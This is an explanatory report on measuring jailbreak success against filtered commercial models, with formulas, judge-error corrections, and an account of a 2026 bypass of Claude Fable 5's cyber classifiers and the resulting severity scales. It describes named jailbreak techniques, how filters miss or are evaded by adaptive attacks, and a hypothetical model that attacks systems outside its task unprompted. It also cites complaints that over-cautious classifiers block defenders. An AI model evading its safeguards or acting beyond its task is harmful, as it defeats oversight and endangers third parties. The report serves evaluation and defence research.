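Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. After the withdrawal in June, it restored access first to US organisations that the US government had approved. These customers were monitored too. In June, AWS required anyone calling Mythos 5 through Bedrock to share their data with Anthropic, as it did for Fable 5.

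The partners received Mythos to find and fix flaws in software. Comparing it with Fable to measure the classifiers' effect isn't their job, and a company that depends on Anthropic for access has little reason to publish an embarrassing result. A university laboratory might want to run this experiment but has no obvious way to get Mythos.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets users apply for adjusted access when the company's real-time safeguards interfere with their security work. Verification doesn't necessarily give them adjusted access to every model. In July 2026, Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to keep blocking penetration testing and red teaming (authorised simulated attacks) until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust.

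Government institutes have deeper access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them in June. Anthropic has also promised to give designated US government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide engineers and computing power for the tests. The partners can then measure a model's capabilities separately from what its safeguards block.

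Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before their release. Suppose such an institute gives an unreleased model a security task inside a simulated network, with the developer's cyber classifiers off. Suppose also that in 30 of 100 runs, the model completes an attack on a system outside the task without being asked to.

This invented 30% would measure how often the model, on its own initiative, went from an assigned task to a completed attack on something it had no permission to touch. It would not be a jailbreak success rate, because nobody tried to get harmful help from the model. It also wouldn't show how often this would happen with the classifiers on, or outside a simulation. Such a figure would still be valuable because a customer who can't switch off the classifiers could not produce it. With them running, the customer might see only a blocked request, not what the model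 would have done next.

### How access shapes the evidence

The tests that outsiders can run determine which weaknesses become public. Suppose a model has one weakness that takes 50 attempts to find and another that takes 50,000. If the provider suspends ordinary accounts after about 5,000 flagged prompts, university researchers using those accounts will find and publish only the first. Readers of their papers would conclude that the model's weaknesses are easy to find and perhaps easy to fix, because the second is missing from the literature.

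Governments and developers concentrate their special access on cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the best evidence about how closed models behave without classifiers comes from those fields. Harassment, discrimination and bad advice to people in crisis affect more users day to day, but evidence on them comes mostly from ordinary accounts, where the tester can't be sure what the model would have done without the classifiers.

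Providers can also influence what testers publish. Microsoft's code restricts what a customer can do with harmful output, a bounty may require testers to keep their findings confidential, and a Glasswing partner can lose its access. A government institute is more independent, but it still needs the developer to supply the unreleased model and switch off the classifiers. When such a tester reports nothing about a model, there may have been no problem to find, or the tester may not have had permission to look for one or to publish the results. A paper can remove some of this doubt by stating who granted access, which safeguards were off, whether monitoring could have stopped the test, and whether the provider had any say over the text.

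## Counting successes when a filter intervenes

The system-level attack success rate, or delivered success rate D, is the share of attack prompts that bring the customer harmful help. It is the product of three chances:

D = a × c × o

Here, a is the chance that a prompt passes the input filter, c is the chance that the model complies with a prompt that has passed, and o is the chance that the resulting answer passes the output filter. The effect of a developer classifier is included in a if it stops the request before the answer begins, and in o if it stops the answer midway.

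Suppose a laboratory sends 1,000 attack prompts. The input filter blocks 600, the model complies with 120 of the other 400, and the output filter stops 60 of those 120 answers. Then:

D = 400/1,000 × 120/400 × 60/120 = 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06

The delivered rate is 6% of all prompts, or 15% (60 of 400) if the laboratory excludes the blocked prompts. The 6% rate is how often this set of prompts gets harmful help from the service. The 15% rate is closer to what an attacker would achieve by learning which prompts pass the input filter and sending only those.

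Dropping the blocked prompts can reverse a comparison between services. If a second service has no filters and its model complies with 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, its rate is 10% either way. The filtered service looks safer than the second when blocked prompts are counted, at 6%, but more dangerous when they are dropped, at 15%.

The model's own compliance rate is much harder to pin down. It complied with 30% of the prompts that passed, but nobody saw its response to the other 600. If it would have refused them all, it would comply with 120 of 1,000 prompts without the input filter, or 12%. If it would have complied with them all, the figure would be 72%. In general:

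a × c ≤ compliance without the input filter ≤ a × c + (1 − a)

The width of this range, 1 − a, is the share of prompts that the filter blocked. With 1,000 prompts, the delivered rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.7% to 7.6%. Sending ten times as many prompts would reduce that uncertainty, but the 60-point range would stay as wide. Loosening the filter would narrow the range. If the loosest setting Azure permits blocked only 150 of the same prompts, and the model complied with 200 of the remaining 850, the range would be 20% to 35%.

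The 30% may not apply to the blocked prompts, because they are not a random sample. The count of 120 compliant answers may also be uncertain. Azure usually returns no text when it blocks an answer, so the tester sees 60 harmful answers and 60 empty ones. An output filter could block a refusal that repeats the harmful request, so the tester can't assume that the model complied whenever an answer is empty. If none of the empty answers were compliance, the model complied with only 15% of the prompts that passed, and the range without an input filter becomes 6% to 66%. A tester who can't tell how many of the empty answers were compliance has to report the combined range, 6% to 72%. On Bedrock, a tester avoids this problem by collecting the answers first and running the guardrail on them afterwards.

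### Coding each outcome

A script needs a rule for every way a request can end, and the right rule depends on which rate the tester wants.

| Outcome | Delivered rate | Model's compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| A filter or classifier stops the prompt | Failed attack | Leave out, and report how many |
| The model refuses in words | Failed attack | No compliance |
| A filter or classifier stops the whole answer | Failed attack | Unknown, so report a range |
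| A filter or classifier cuts the answer off | Judge the text that arrived | Judge the text that arrived, as a minimum |
| A guardrail masks part of the answer | Judge the masked text | Judge the original text in the trace |
| A fallback model answers | Judge the answer, and credit it to the service | Leave out, because a classifier stopped the first model |
| Azure's filter fails to run | Judge the answer, but report it separately | Judge the answer |
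| Rate limit, account error or malformed request | Fix the cause and resend | Fix the cause and resend |
| Timeout | Resend, and report a range if it recurs | Same |

Timeouts may not be random, because a long, detailed answer takes longer to write than a short refusal. A tester who drops them may therefore be dropping successes. If 20 of the 1,000 requests time out on every try and the service delivers 60 harmful answers to the rest, the delivered rate is between 6% and 8%.

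A script should automatically resend a prompt only when the failure is unrelated to the content. If it also resends blocked prompts until they pass the filter, those prompts get more attempts than the others, and the success rate is no longer based on one attempt per prompt.

Coding mistakes can move the result in either direction. The figures below vary the worked example.

| Mistake | What the tester reports | Correct delivered rate |
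|---|---|---|
| Drops blocked prompts without saying so | 60 of 400, or 15% | 6% |
| Passes empty responses to a keyword judge, which finds no apology | 720 of 1,000, or 72% | 6% |
| Counts 100 rate-limit errors as failed attacks | 54 of 1,000, or 5.4% | 54 of 900, or 6% |
| Ignores usable fragments in 20 of the cut-off answers | 60 of 1,000, or 6% | 80 of 1,000, or 8% |

The same 660 blocks can also distort the refusal rate. If a Bedrock guardrail returns an apology for each one, a keyword judge will count 940 of the 1,000 prompts as refused by the model, or 94%. The model actually refused 280 of the 400 prompts it received, or 70%.

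Fallback answers need their own column in the data so that a substitute model's answers aren't counted as the first model's. If a substitute answers 100 of the blocked prompts and gives harmful help with 10 of them, the service has delivered harmful help 70 times in 1,000, or 7%, but the first model's share is still 6%.

### Attacks against the whole pipeline

In a December 2025 study of jailbreaks and filters, Xin and colleagues measured most of the quantities in the product. They ran ten attacks against five open-weight models and two OpenAI models, and checked the prompts and answers with six filters. Four filters were classifiers trained for moderation or attack detection. The fifth was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers prompted to classify texts as harmful or not. The sixth, GradSafe, uses a model's gradients and can check only prompts.

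Each of the 417 harmful requests had a harmless partner on the same topic, used to measure false alarms. For example, the partner of a request for bomb-making instructions asked how bomb technology had evolved. The table gives each filter's false alarms on the harmless requests and the share of two attacks on GPT-4o that it missed at both checks.

| Filter | False alarms on harmless requests | CodeChameleon attacks undetected | Crescendo attacks undetected |
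|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5% | 41% | 23% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 13% | 4% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 0% | 48% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 100% | 3% |
| o3 | 14% | 2% | 1% |

PromptGuard detected every attack, but its detection rate is worthless because it also flagged every harmless request. The paper's conclusion that some filter could catch nearly every attack does not depend on PromptGuard, since o3 also missed very few. But o3 took about seven seconds per sample, compared with 0.03 seconds for LlamaGuard, and wrongly flagged one harmless request in seven. A platform that serves millions of ordinary customers is unlikely to accept either that delay or that many false alarms.

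An undetected attack is not necessarily a successful one, because the "undetected" column includes prompts that the model refused. Let S be the success rate without a filter and U the undetected share. The delivered rate then has these limits:

max(0, S + U − 1) ≤ D ≤ min(S, U)

CodeChameleon succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-4o without a filter, and OpenAI's moderation service missed 41% of its attempts. The share of attempts that would both pass the filter and succeed is therefore between 12% and 41%. It is 29%, the product of the two figures, only if the filter missed successful and failed attacks equally often. Combining a filter's detection rate from one paper with a model's compliance rate from another in this way requires the same assumption.

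Some entries in the paper's tables can't be right. For an attack called PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, the moderation service caught 57% of prompts on entry, yet 50% are listed as passing both checks, when at most 43% could have. The tables are still informative about large differences between filters, but not about differences of a few points.

### Azure, Bedrock and attackers who adapt

Neither Microsoft's nor Amazon's filter was among the six tested, so the study gives no detection rate for Azure or Bedrock. A tester also can't use the rate of the filter that seems most similar, because the results depend heavily on the attack. InjecGuard caught every CodeChameleon attempt and missed nearly half of Crescendo's, while GradSafe did almost the opposite. On Bedrock without a guardrail or a developer classifier, a and o are both 1, and the delivered rate is the model's compliance rate.

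The broader finding that a filter stops many attacks designed to work on a bare model probably carries over to both platforms, because attack developers had little reason to disguise prompts from a filter they weren't testing against. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters can often block existing attacks, especially those not explicitly designed to get past them, but acknowledge that their budget didn't allow many attempts.

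Attacks aimed at the model also make harmful requests harder for a filter to detect. LlamaGuard recognised 96% of plain harmful requests in the study but only 38% of the PAIR prompts sent to GPT-4o. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports a similar fall: the success rates of LlamaGuard and OpenAI's moderation service dropped by between 24% and 37% when harmful prompts included a jailbreak. None of the existing filters it tested stopped more than 58% of those attacks. The paper proposes its own filter, which scored 92%, so its low figures for rival filters deserve some caution.

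An attacker who adapts to the filter raises a, the chance of getting in. That may lower c, because a prompt disguised well enough to pass the filter may also be harder for the model to interpret. Xin and colleagues found that some attacks that evaded detection worked less well overall. But this trade-off does not always occur. Davies and colleagues' automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers got past them on nearly every prompt while reducing the model's ability only slightly. A delivered rate measured with fixed prompts is therefore a poor guide to what a patient attacker could achieve.

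More recent tests of commercial models show how much the result depends on the company. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models in July for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known techniques, had experts write another 500, and tried them on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five subject areas.

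| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These zeros fit the view that good safeguards stop fixed attacks, but some harmful answers could still have got through, because a jailbreak that worked on 70% of the biology requests and on nothing else would not count as a success. The researchers also excluded every attack that adapts to the target's responses, including the one that had beaten Anthropic's classifiers. They state that their result doesn't guarantee security.

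### What the judge counts as success

The judge decides which of the texts that arrive count towards c and D. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues found that the same attack had a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a language model with a written rubric. The attack translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, for a total of 150 attempts across the three models.

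The answers explain much of the gap. In 31 of 50 cases on one model, the answer only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching scored these answers as successes because they contained no apology, although they gave no help. For another attack, the rubric was less strict than the classifier, counting 56 successes out of 150 where the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked their rubric-based judge against human labels, so its 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate either.

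In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used human labels, sorting answers into five groups: refusals, irrelevant answers, answers too vague to help, answers with wrong or unworkable instructions, and successes. Five graduate students graded the results of five attacks on four models, with 200 requests for each pair of attack and model. The students found an average success rate of 11%. On the same attacks, matching refusal phrases gave 70%, a GPT-4 judge 39%, a rubric-based judge called StrongREJECT 21% and OpenAI's moderation service 2%.

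Strict grading suits some harms better than others. Wrong instructions for making a weapon may be useless, but a threatening letter does harm whether or not it is accurate. The rate also depends on how partial help is counted. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partially successful answers as successes. If 20 of the 60 delivered answers in the worked example were only partly useful, the rate would be 6% under that rule and 4% under a rule that required complete help.

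*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests several judges on the same 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with obvious refusals removed. People had labelled 73 of these answers (22%) as successful. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

| Judge | Share of the 73 successes it found | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal check plus LlamaGuard | 0% | 0% |
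| StrongREJECT | 26% | About 8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 85% | 35% |
| JailbreakRadar's judge | 99% | 92% |
| JailMeter | 95% | 22% |

JailMeter did best, but the researchers who built this judge also chose the definition of success and labelled the answers. Accuracy can be a misleading measure, as the LlamaGuard row shows. LlamaGuard found no successes but was still right about 78% of the answers, because 78% were failures.

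The percentage of answers on which a judge agrees with humans is misleading for the same reason. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of attacks spread over several turns, Llama Guard's verdicts matched people's on 79.2% of the answers from both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.12 for the first model and 0.34 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two other judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% for two of the models.

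### Correcting for the judge's errors

A filter makes real successes rare, so the judge's false alarms matter more. Let t be the share of harmful answers the judge catches, f the share of other answers it wrongly calls harmful, and α the true success rate among the answers it reads. Nguyen and colleagues give the reported rate R, and solving for α gives the correction:

R = t × α + f × (1 − α)

α = (R − f) / (t − f)

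*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Yang Gao, 2026) tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 human-labelled answers. The classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers.

In the worked example, the judge reads 340 texts: 60 harmful answers and 280 refusals. With Gao's error rates, it would flag about 58 of the harmful answers and 45 of the refusals, for a delivered rate of 10.3% when the truth is 6%. The correction works as follows:

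α = (103/340 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16) ≈ 0.176

That is about 60 of the 340 texts, which brings the rate back to 6%. The judge would probably make fewer mistakes on plain refusals than this calculation assumes, so a tester should measure t and f on answers from the run itself.

Gao proposes a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right). In the example this gives 10.3% × 0.835 = 8.6%, which is still too high. Precision falls as successes become rarer, because there are more harmless answers and the judge wrongly flags a fixed share of them. The two studies of the HarmBench classifier show this. Its precision was 83.5% on Gao's set, where 45% of the answers were harmful, and 53% on Huang and colleagues' set, where 22% were. Its false-alarm rate changed much less, from 16% to 21%.

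Using a general language model as the judge doesn't reliably fix the problem. The GPT-4 judge in Liu and colleagues' study counted more than three times as many successes as people did. The three small open models that Gao tried missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers, though Gao admits that better instructions might have helped them. Adding a sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer also reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. A model that apologises and then helps anyway could therefore fool such a judge without anyone intending it.

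The safeguards under test can also make a hosted judge fail. If a tester sends harmful answers to a judge on Azure, Azure treats them as prompts, and its input filter may block them. The judge may also refuse to assess them. A script that records a missing verdict as a failed attack would then drop the most harmful answers from the success count first. To reduce such refusals, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* used a judge model without the usual restrictions. A laboratory can run such a model on its own computer, outside the platform's filters.

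Filtered tests have the advantage of leaving fewer answers to read. Two people could read all 340 in the example in a few days and would hardly need an automated judge. In a larger run, they could read every answer the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest.

### How many attempts each request gets

More attempts give an attack more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and a request counts as a success when the judge flags any of 50 answers, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. A test of a perfectly safe model could thus report an attack success rate of nearly 40%. This calculation by Nguyen and colleagues assumes that the errors are independent. A judge that makes the same mistake every time would falsely count fewer requests.

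Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks, rewriting and DeepInception, on the model Vicuna. With five separate searches of up to five rounds each, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with a single try. When rewriting had one search of up to five rounds and DeepInception had five tries, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The experiment changed both the number of searches and the number of answers for rewriting, so it doesn't isolate either effect. The researchers also did not repeat the runs to see how much the figures vary by chance.

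Attack studies also need a baseline with the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without a jailbreak. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the trained classifier for 80% and the rubric-based judge for 50%. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. If a paper gives its attack 100 tries and compares it with a single try without a jailbreak, much of the apparent gain may come from the extra 99 tries.

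The baseline is just as necessary on Azure and Bedrock, but it may behave differently there. A classifier that blocks a plain request will probably block it again, so 100 tries may be equivalent to one. The attack's wording varies, so each of its 100 tries is a new chance to pass the filter. The difference between attack and baseline then partly measures how consistently the filter reacts to identical text.

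### A minimum report

A reader needs enough information to recalculate the rate under different choices. The right-hand column shows what the laboratory in the worked example might have published if it had run the test on Azure.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Platform and route | Azure, direct call to the model, no agent, one named region |
| Dates | 9 to 11 November 2026 |
| Model version | Exact version from the portal, automatic upgrades off, fallback not in use |
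| Filter settings | Default guardrail: harm thresholds at Medium, prompt-attack detector on |
| Raw outcomes | 600 with status 400 and content_filter; 60 with status 200 and content_filter; 340 with status 200 and stop; no filter errors or timeouts |
| Attempts | 50 requests, 20 fixed wordings each, one try per wording |
| Judge | Two people read all 340 answers and counted only complete, usable help |
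| Delivered rate, all prompts | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |
| Delivered rate, blocked prompts dropped | 60 of 400, or 15% |
| Requests with at least one success | 18 of 50, or 36% |
| Model's compliance without the input filter | Between 6% and 72% |

The raw outcome counts matter most, because a reader can use them to calculate both delivered rates even if the paper gives only one. Readers can also use them to find mistakes. If the counts don't add up to 1,000, the laboratory has left something out. If a paper on Fable 5 reports thousands of harmful prompts and no classifier refusals, its script probably missed the refusals.

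If the laboratory uses an automated judge, the entry should give the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and report t and f for a sample of answers from the same run. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend keeping failed calls, retries and any verdicts the script couldn't read. For an attack that searches for its own prompts, they would record every model call made during the search, including calls to helper models, and the rule that ended the search.

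Most of this fits in a file with one row per attempt: an identifier for the request and the wording, the time, the status code, the stop reason, the filter or classifier that acted, the model that answered and the judge's verdict. The file doesn't have to include harmful text, so a laboratory can probably publish it even where Microsoft's terms restrict sharing the answers.

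## What a reported bypass shows about danger

An attack success rate measures how often attacks get harmful help from a model, but not how much damage that help could do. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the potential damage in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and obtained software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). The government treated the bypass as a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor.

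### The withdrawal and the return

| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its researchers' report |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
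| 26 June | The government lets named US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services |

The details of the phone calls come from unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials about the model. One official told Axios that the administration had first spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily.

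Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The size of the withdrawal therefore doesn't show how serious the bypass was.

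On 30 June, Anthropic promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a call through Bedrock's US profile succeeded within hours, at 15:50 Japanese time on 1 July (2:50 a.m. in New York). The global profile still failed, and the bedrock-mantle endpoint did not recognise the model. Stockholm was one of the two Regions listing Fable 5 on 10 June but not one of the five on 1 July, so a script written for Stockholm before the withdrawal could have failed for that reason alone. Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have published the date Fable 5 returned to its cloud.

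### The comparison with weaker models

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic named, including the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

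Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also concluded that the bypass had only got past the classifiers' safety margin, the probably harmless requests they block as a precaution.

The comparison supports the first conclusion for the flaws in the report. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, an attacker gains little by getting it from Fable 5. The second conclusion is harder to accept in full. Anthropic's list of cyber uses puts exploit development in a high-risk group that it wants Fable 5 to block, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By those categories, the exploit code seems to lie beyond the margin, however easy it was to write. Anthropic may regard a demonstration of a simple flaw as ordinary defensive work, but it doesn't explain how it distinguishes such work from exploit development.

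The margin is also hard to apply to searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic classes finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other tools can already find it, and as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily do so. The same request can therefore be low-risk for one program and high-risk for another, and a classifier has to rate the request's risk before anyone knows what the model will find.

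The comparison also leaves open whether the bypass would have worked on harder flaws. Suppose a laboratory collects 20 flaws that older models can find and 20 that only Mythos 5 can find, then runs Fable 5 with the bypass on all 40. These are two invented results:

| | Flaws found that older models also find | Flaws found that only Mythos 5 finds | Gain for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | None |
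| Result 2 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Large |

A comparison limited to the first 20 flaws would look the same in both cases. The Amazon findings, as Anthropic describes them, all belong to that easier group. Anthropic's conclusion may still be right, but the published comparison doesn't rule out the second result.

An outside laboratory could run part of this test by choosing flaws that older models miss even after many attempts. If Fable 5 found them with the bypass, that would show a real gain. If it didn't, the laboratory would also need access to Mythos 5 to tell whether the classifiers had blocked Fable 5 or the model lacked the skill.

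Anthropic's account leaves out the prompts, the number of attempts and the success rates. "Could identify" could describe a model that finds a flaw nine times in ten, one that finds it once in ten, or one that lists 500 suspected flaws, of which five are real. Anthropic's severity criteria give less credit for output that an expert has to sort through, and a fair comparison would apply that rule to the weaker models too.

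Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, described the vulnerabilities the company had seen as minor and previously known. The models may therefore have learned about some of them in training. Success on known flaws is weak evidence of how the same models would compare on undiscovered ones.

### Accounts from the other parties

Most of the public technical account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Fable 5 through Bedrock, so it had commercial reasons not to exaggerate the problem.

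Axios' sources said the Amazon report showed access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. This contradicts Anthropic's claim that the bypass exposed nothing unique to the model. An administration official also told Axios that other models were not such a threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. That reasoning justifies the order only if the bypass gave users more than those other models already offered, which Anthropic disputes.

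The government's public statements don't establish how dangerous the bypass was. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes the concern behind the order but gives no technical evidence about the bypass. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The order was thus partly a response to Anthropic's behavior, which makes it weaker evidence of what the bypass could do.

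Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His wording could mean either that Anthropic had since reduced a real danger or that the government had overestimated the danger.

The most detailed outside view is from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to the Amazon report. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Her view is useful because she read the report, though it was Anthropic, one side of the dispute, that showed it to her. She also campaigned for the model's return and signed an open letter along with dozens of other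 security experts, according to CyberScoop. The signatures show how much defenders wanted the model, but not that they had examined the evidence.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded on 26 June that the severity "remains contested". No independent publication since then appears to have resolved the question.

### The fix and its limits

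Anthropic says its new cyber classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It doesn't state how many prompts it tested or how much their wording varied. It also says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this in its post.

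The new classifier also raises more false alarms. After the model returned, Moussouris objected that over-cautious safeguards block defenders but leave the flaws in their software. If a defender has to use a weaker model for a routine check, the classifier itself harms security.

Blocking one technique reduces an attacker's chances only as far as the next-best technique allows. If sᵢ is the success rate of technique i, an attacker who can choose has a success rate of:

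max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Suppose five techniques succeed 40%, 8%, 5%, 3% and 1% of the time, and a new classifier cuts the first to 1%. The attacker switches to the second and succeeds 8% of the time. That is a large improvement on 40%, but eight times the 1% that "99% blocked" might suggest. The attacker may also invent a sixth technique that the classifier's training data did not include.

Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt. The proof supports Anthropic's view that perfect robustness is probably impossible. It doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find the next gap, which matters more when deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell.

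Searches for universal jailbreaks give some idea of the effort a bypass takes. Timm and colleagues found none for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. Yet according to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute had found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. The result depends on who searches, how they search, and what they count as universal. Timm and colleagues therefore treat a failed search as a lower bound on the effort an attacker using their method would need.

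Improvements may not carry over to the next version either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with two families of attack and counted a success when at least four of five judges ruled the attempt harmful. It found success rates of 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the later Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 figure is a lower bound because one set of tests covered only 27 of 55 subcategories. Fable 5.1's higher rate shows that a newer version can be easier to jailbreak overall, even after its developer has fixed a well-known bypass. It doesn't show that the cyber classifier got worse, because economic crime was among the model's weakest areas.

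### A proposed severity scale

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
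- Breadth is how many different targets or offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the finding CJS-0.

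A hypothetical laboratory tests a model on Bedrock and makes two findings. In Finding A, the model lists flaws in an old web application in 190 of 200 attempts, but a free scanner finds the same flaws. In Finding B, the model writes a working exploit in only 10 of 200 attempts, but the exploits cover several types of flaw and no other public tool can write them. The laboratory spent months on the second technique and has disclosed it only to the model's developer.

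| Criterion | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because a free scanner does as well | 4, the top score, because even experts gain a lot |
| Breadth | Not needed | High, because it works on several types of flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed | Fairly low, because most attempts fail |
| Discoverability | Not needed | 0, because the technique is hard to find and confidential |
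| Result | CJS-0 | A provisional level from the sum, which assessors may raise |

The attack success rate is 95% for Finding A and 5% for Finding B, but Finding B ranks higher on the severity scale. If someone posts Finding B's technique online, its discoverability score rises to the maximum even though the model hasn't changed. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that one of Anthropic's examples, rated CJS-4, is a public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks.

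By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have a capability gain of zero or close to it. A gain of zero would rate it CJS-0, even if anyone could find the technique and use it on the first try. Because the comparison with weaker models can determine the rating, an assessor needs to publish how they made it.

The rating also depends on when it is made. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before other tools did would have been a major finding. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output is rated zero. This is a reasonable way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but it could hide a growing danger. If five companies release models that can all write the same dangerous exploit, jailbreaking a sixth company's model adds little, even though attackers have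 far more help than before.

An older scoring system treats widespread weaknesses differently. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, from an organisation that runs a bug bounty for AI systems, gives this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

In 0DIN's score, BV and BM are the shares of tested vendors and models that the jailbreak affects, RT is the share of subjects it works on, and FD is the quality of the output. With RT at 0.5 and FD at 0.8, a jailbreak that affects one of five vendors and one of ten models scores 4.55, while one that affects three vendors and seven models scores 6.45. The score therefore rises when the same weakness appears in more companies' models, but Anthropic's capability score can fall when those models already offer the same help.

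### Objections to the scale

Resilient Cyber mainly objects that the draft ignores where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. The newsletter compares the draft with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Many organisations used CVSS to decide what to fix first even though it doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw, and a jailbreak score could encourage the same mistake.

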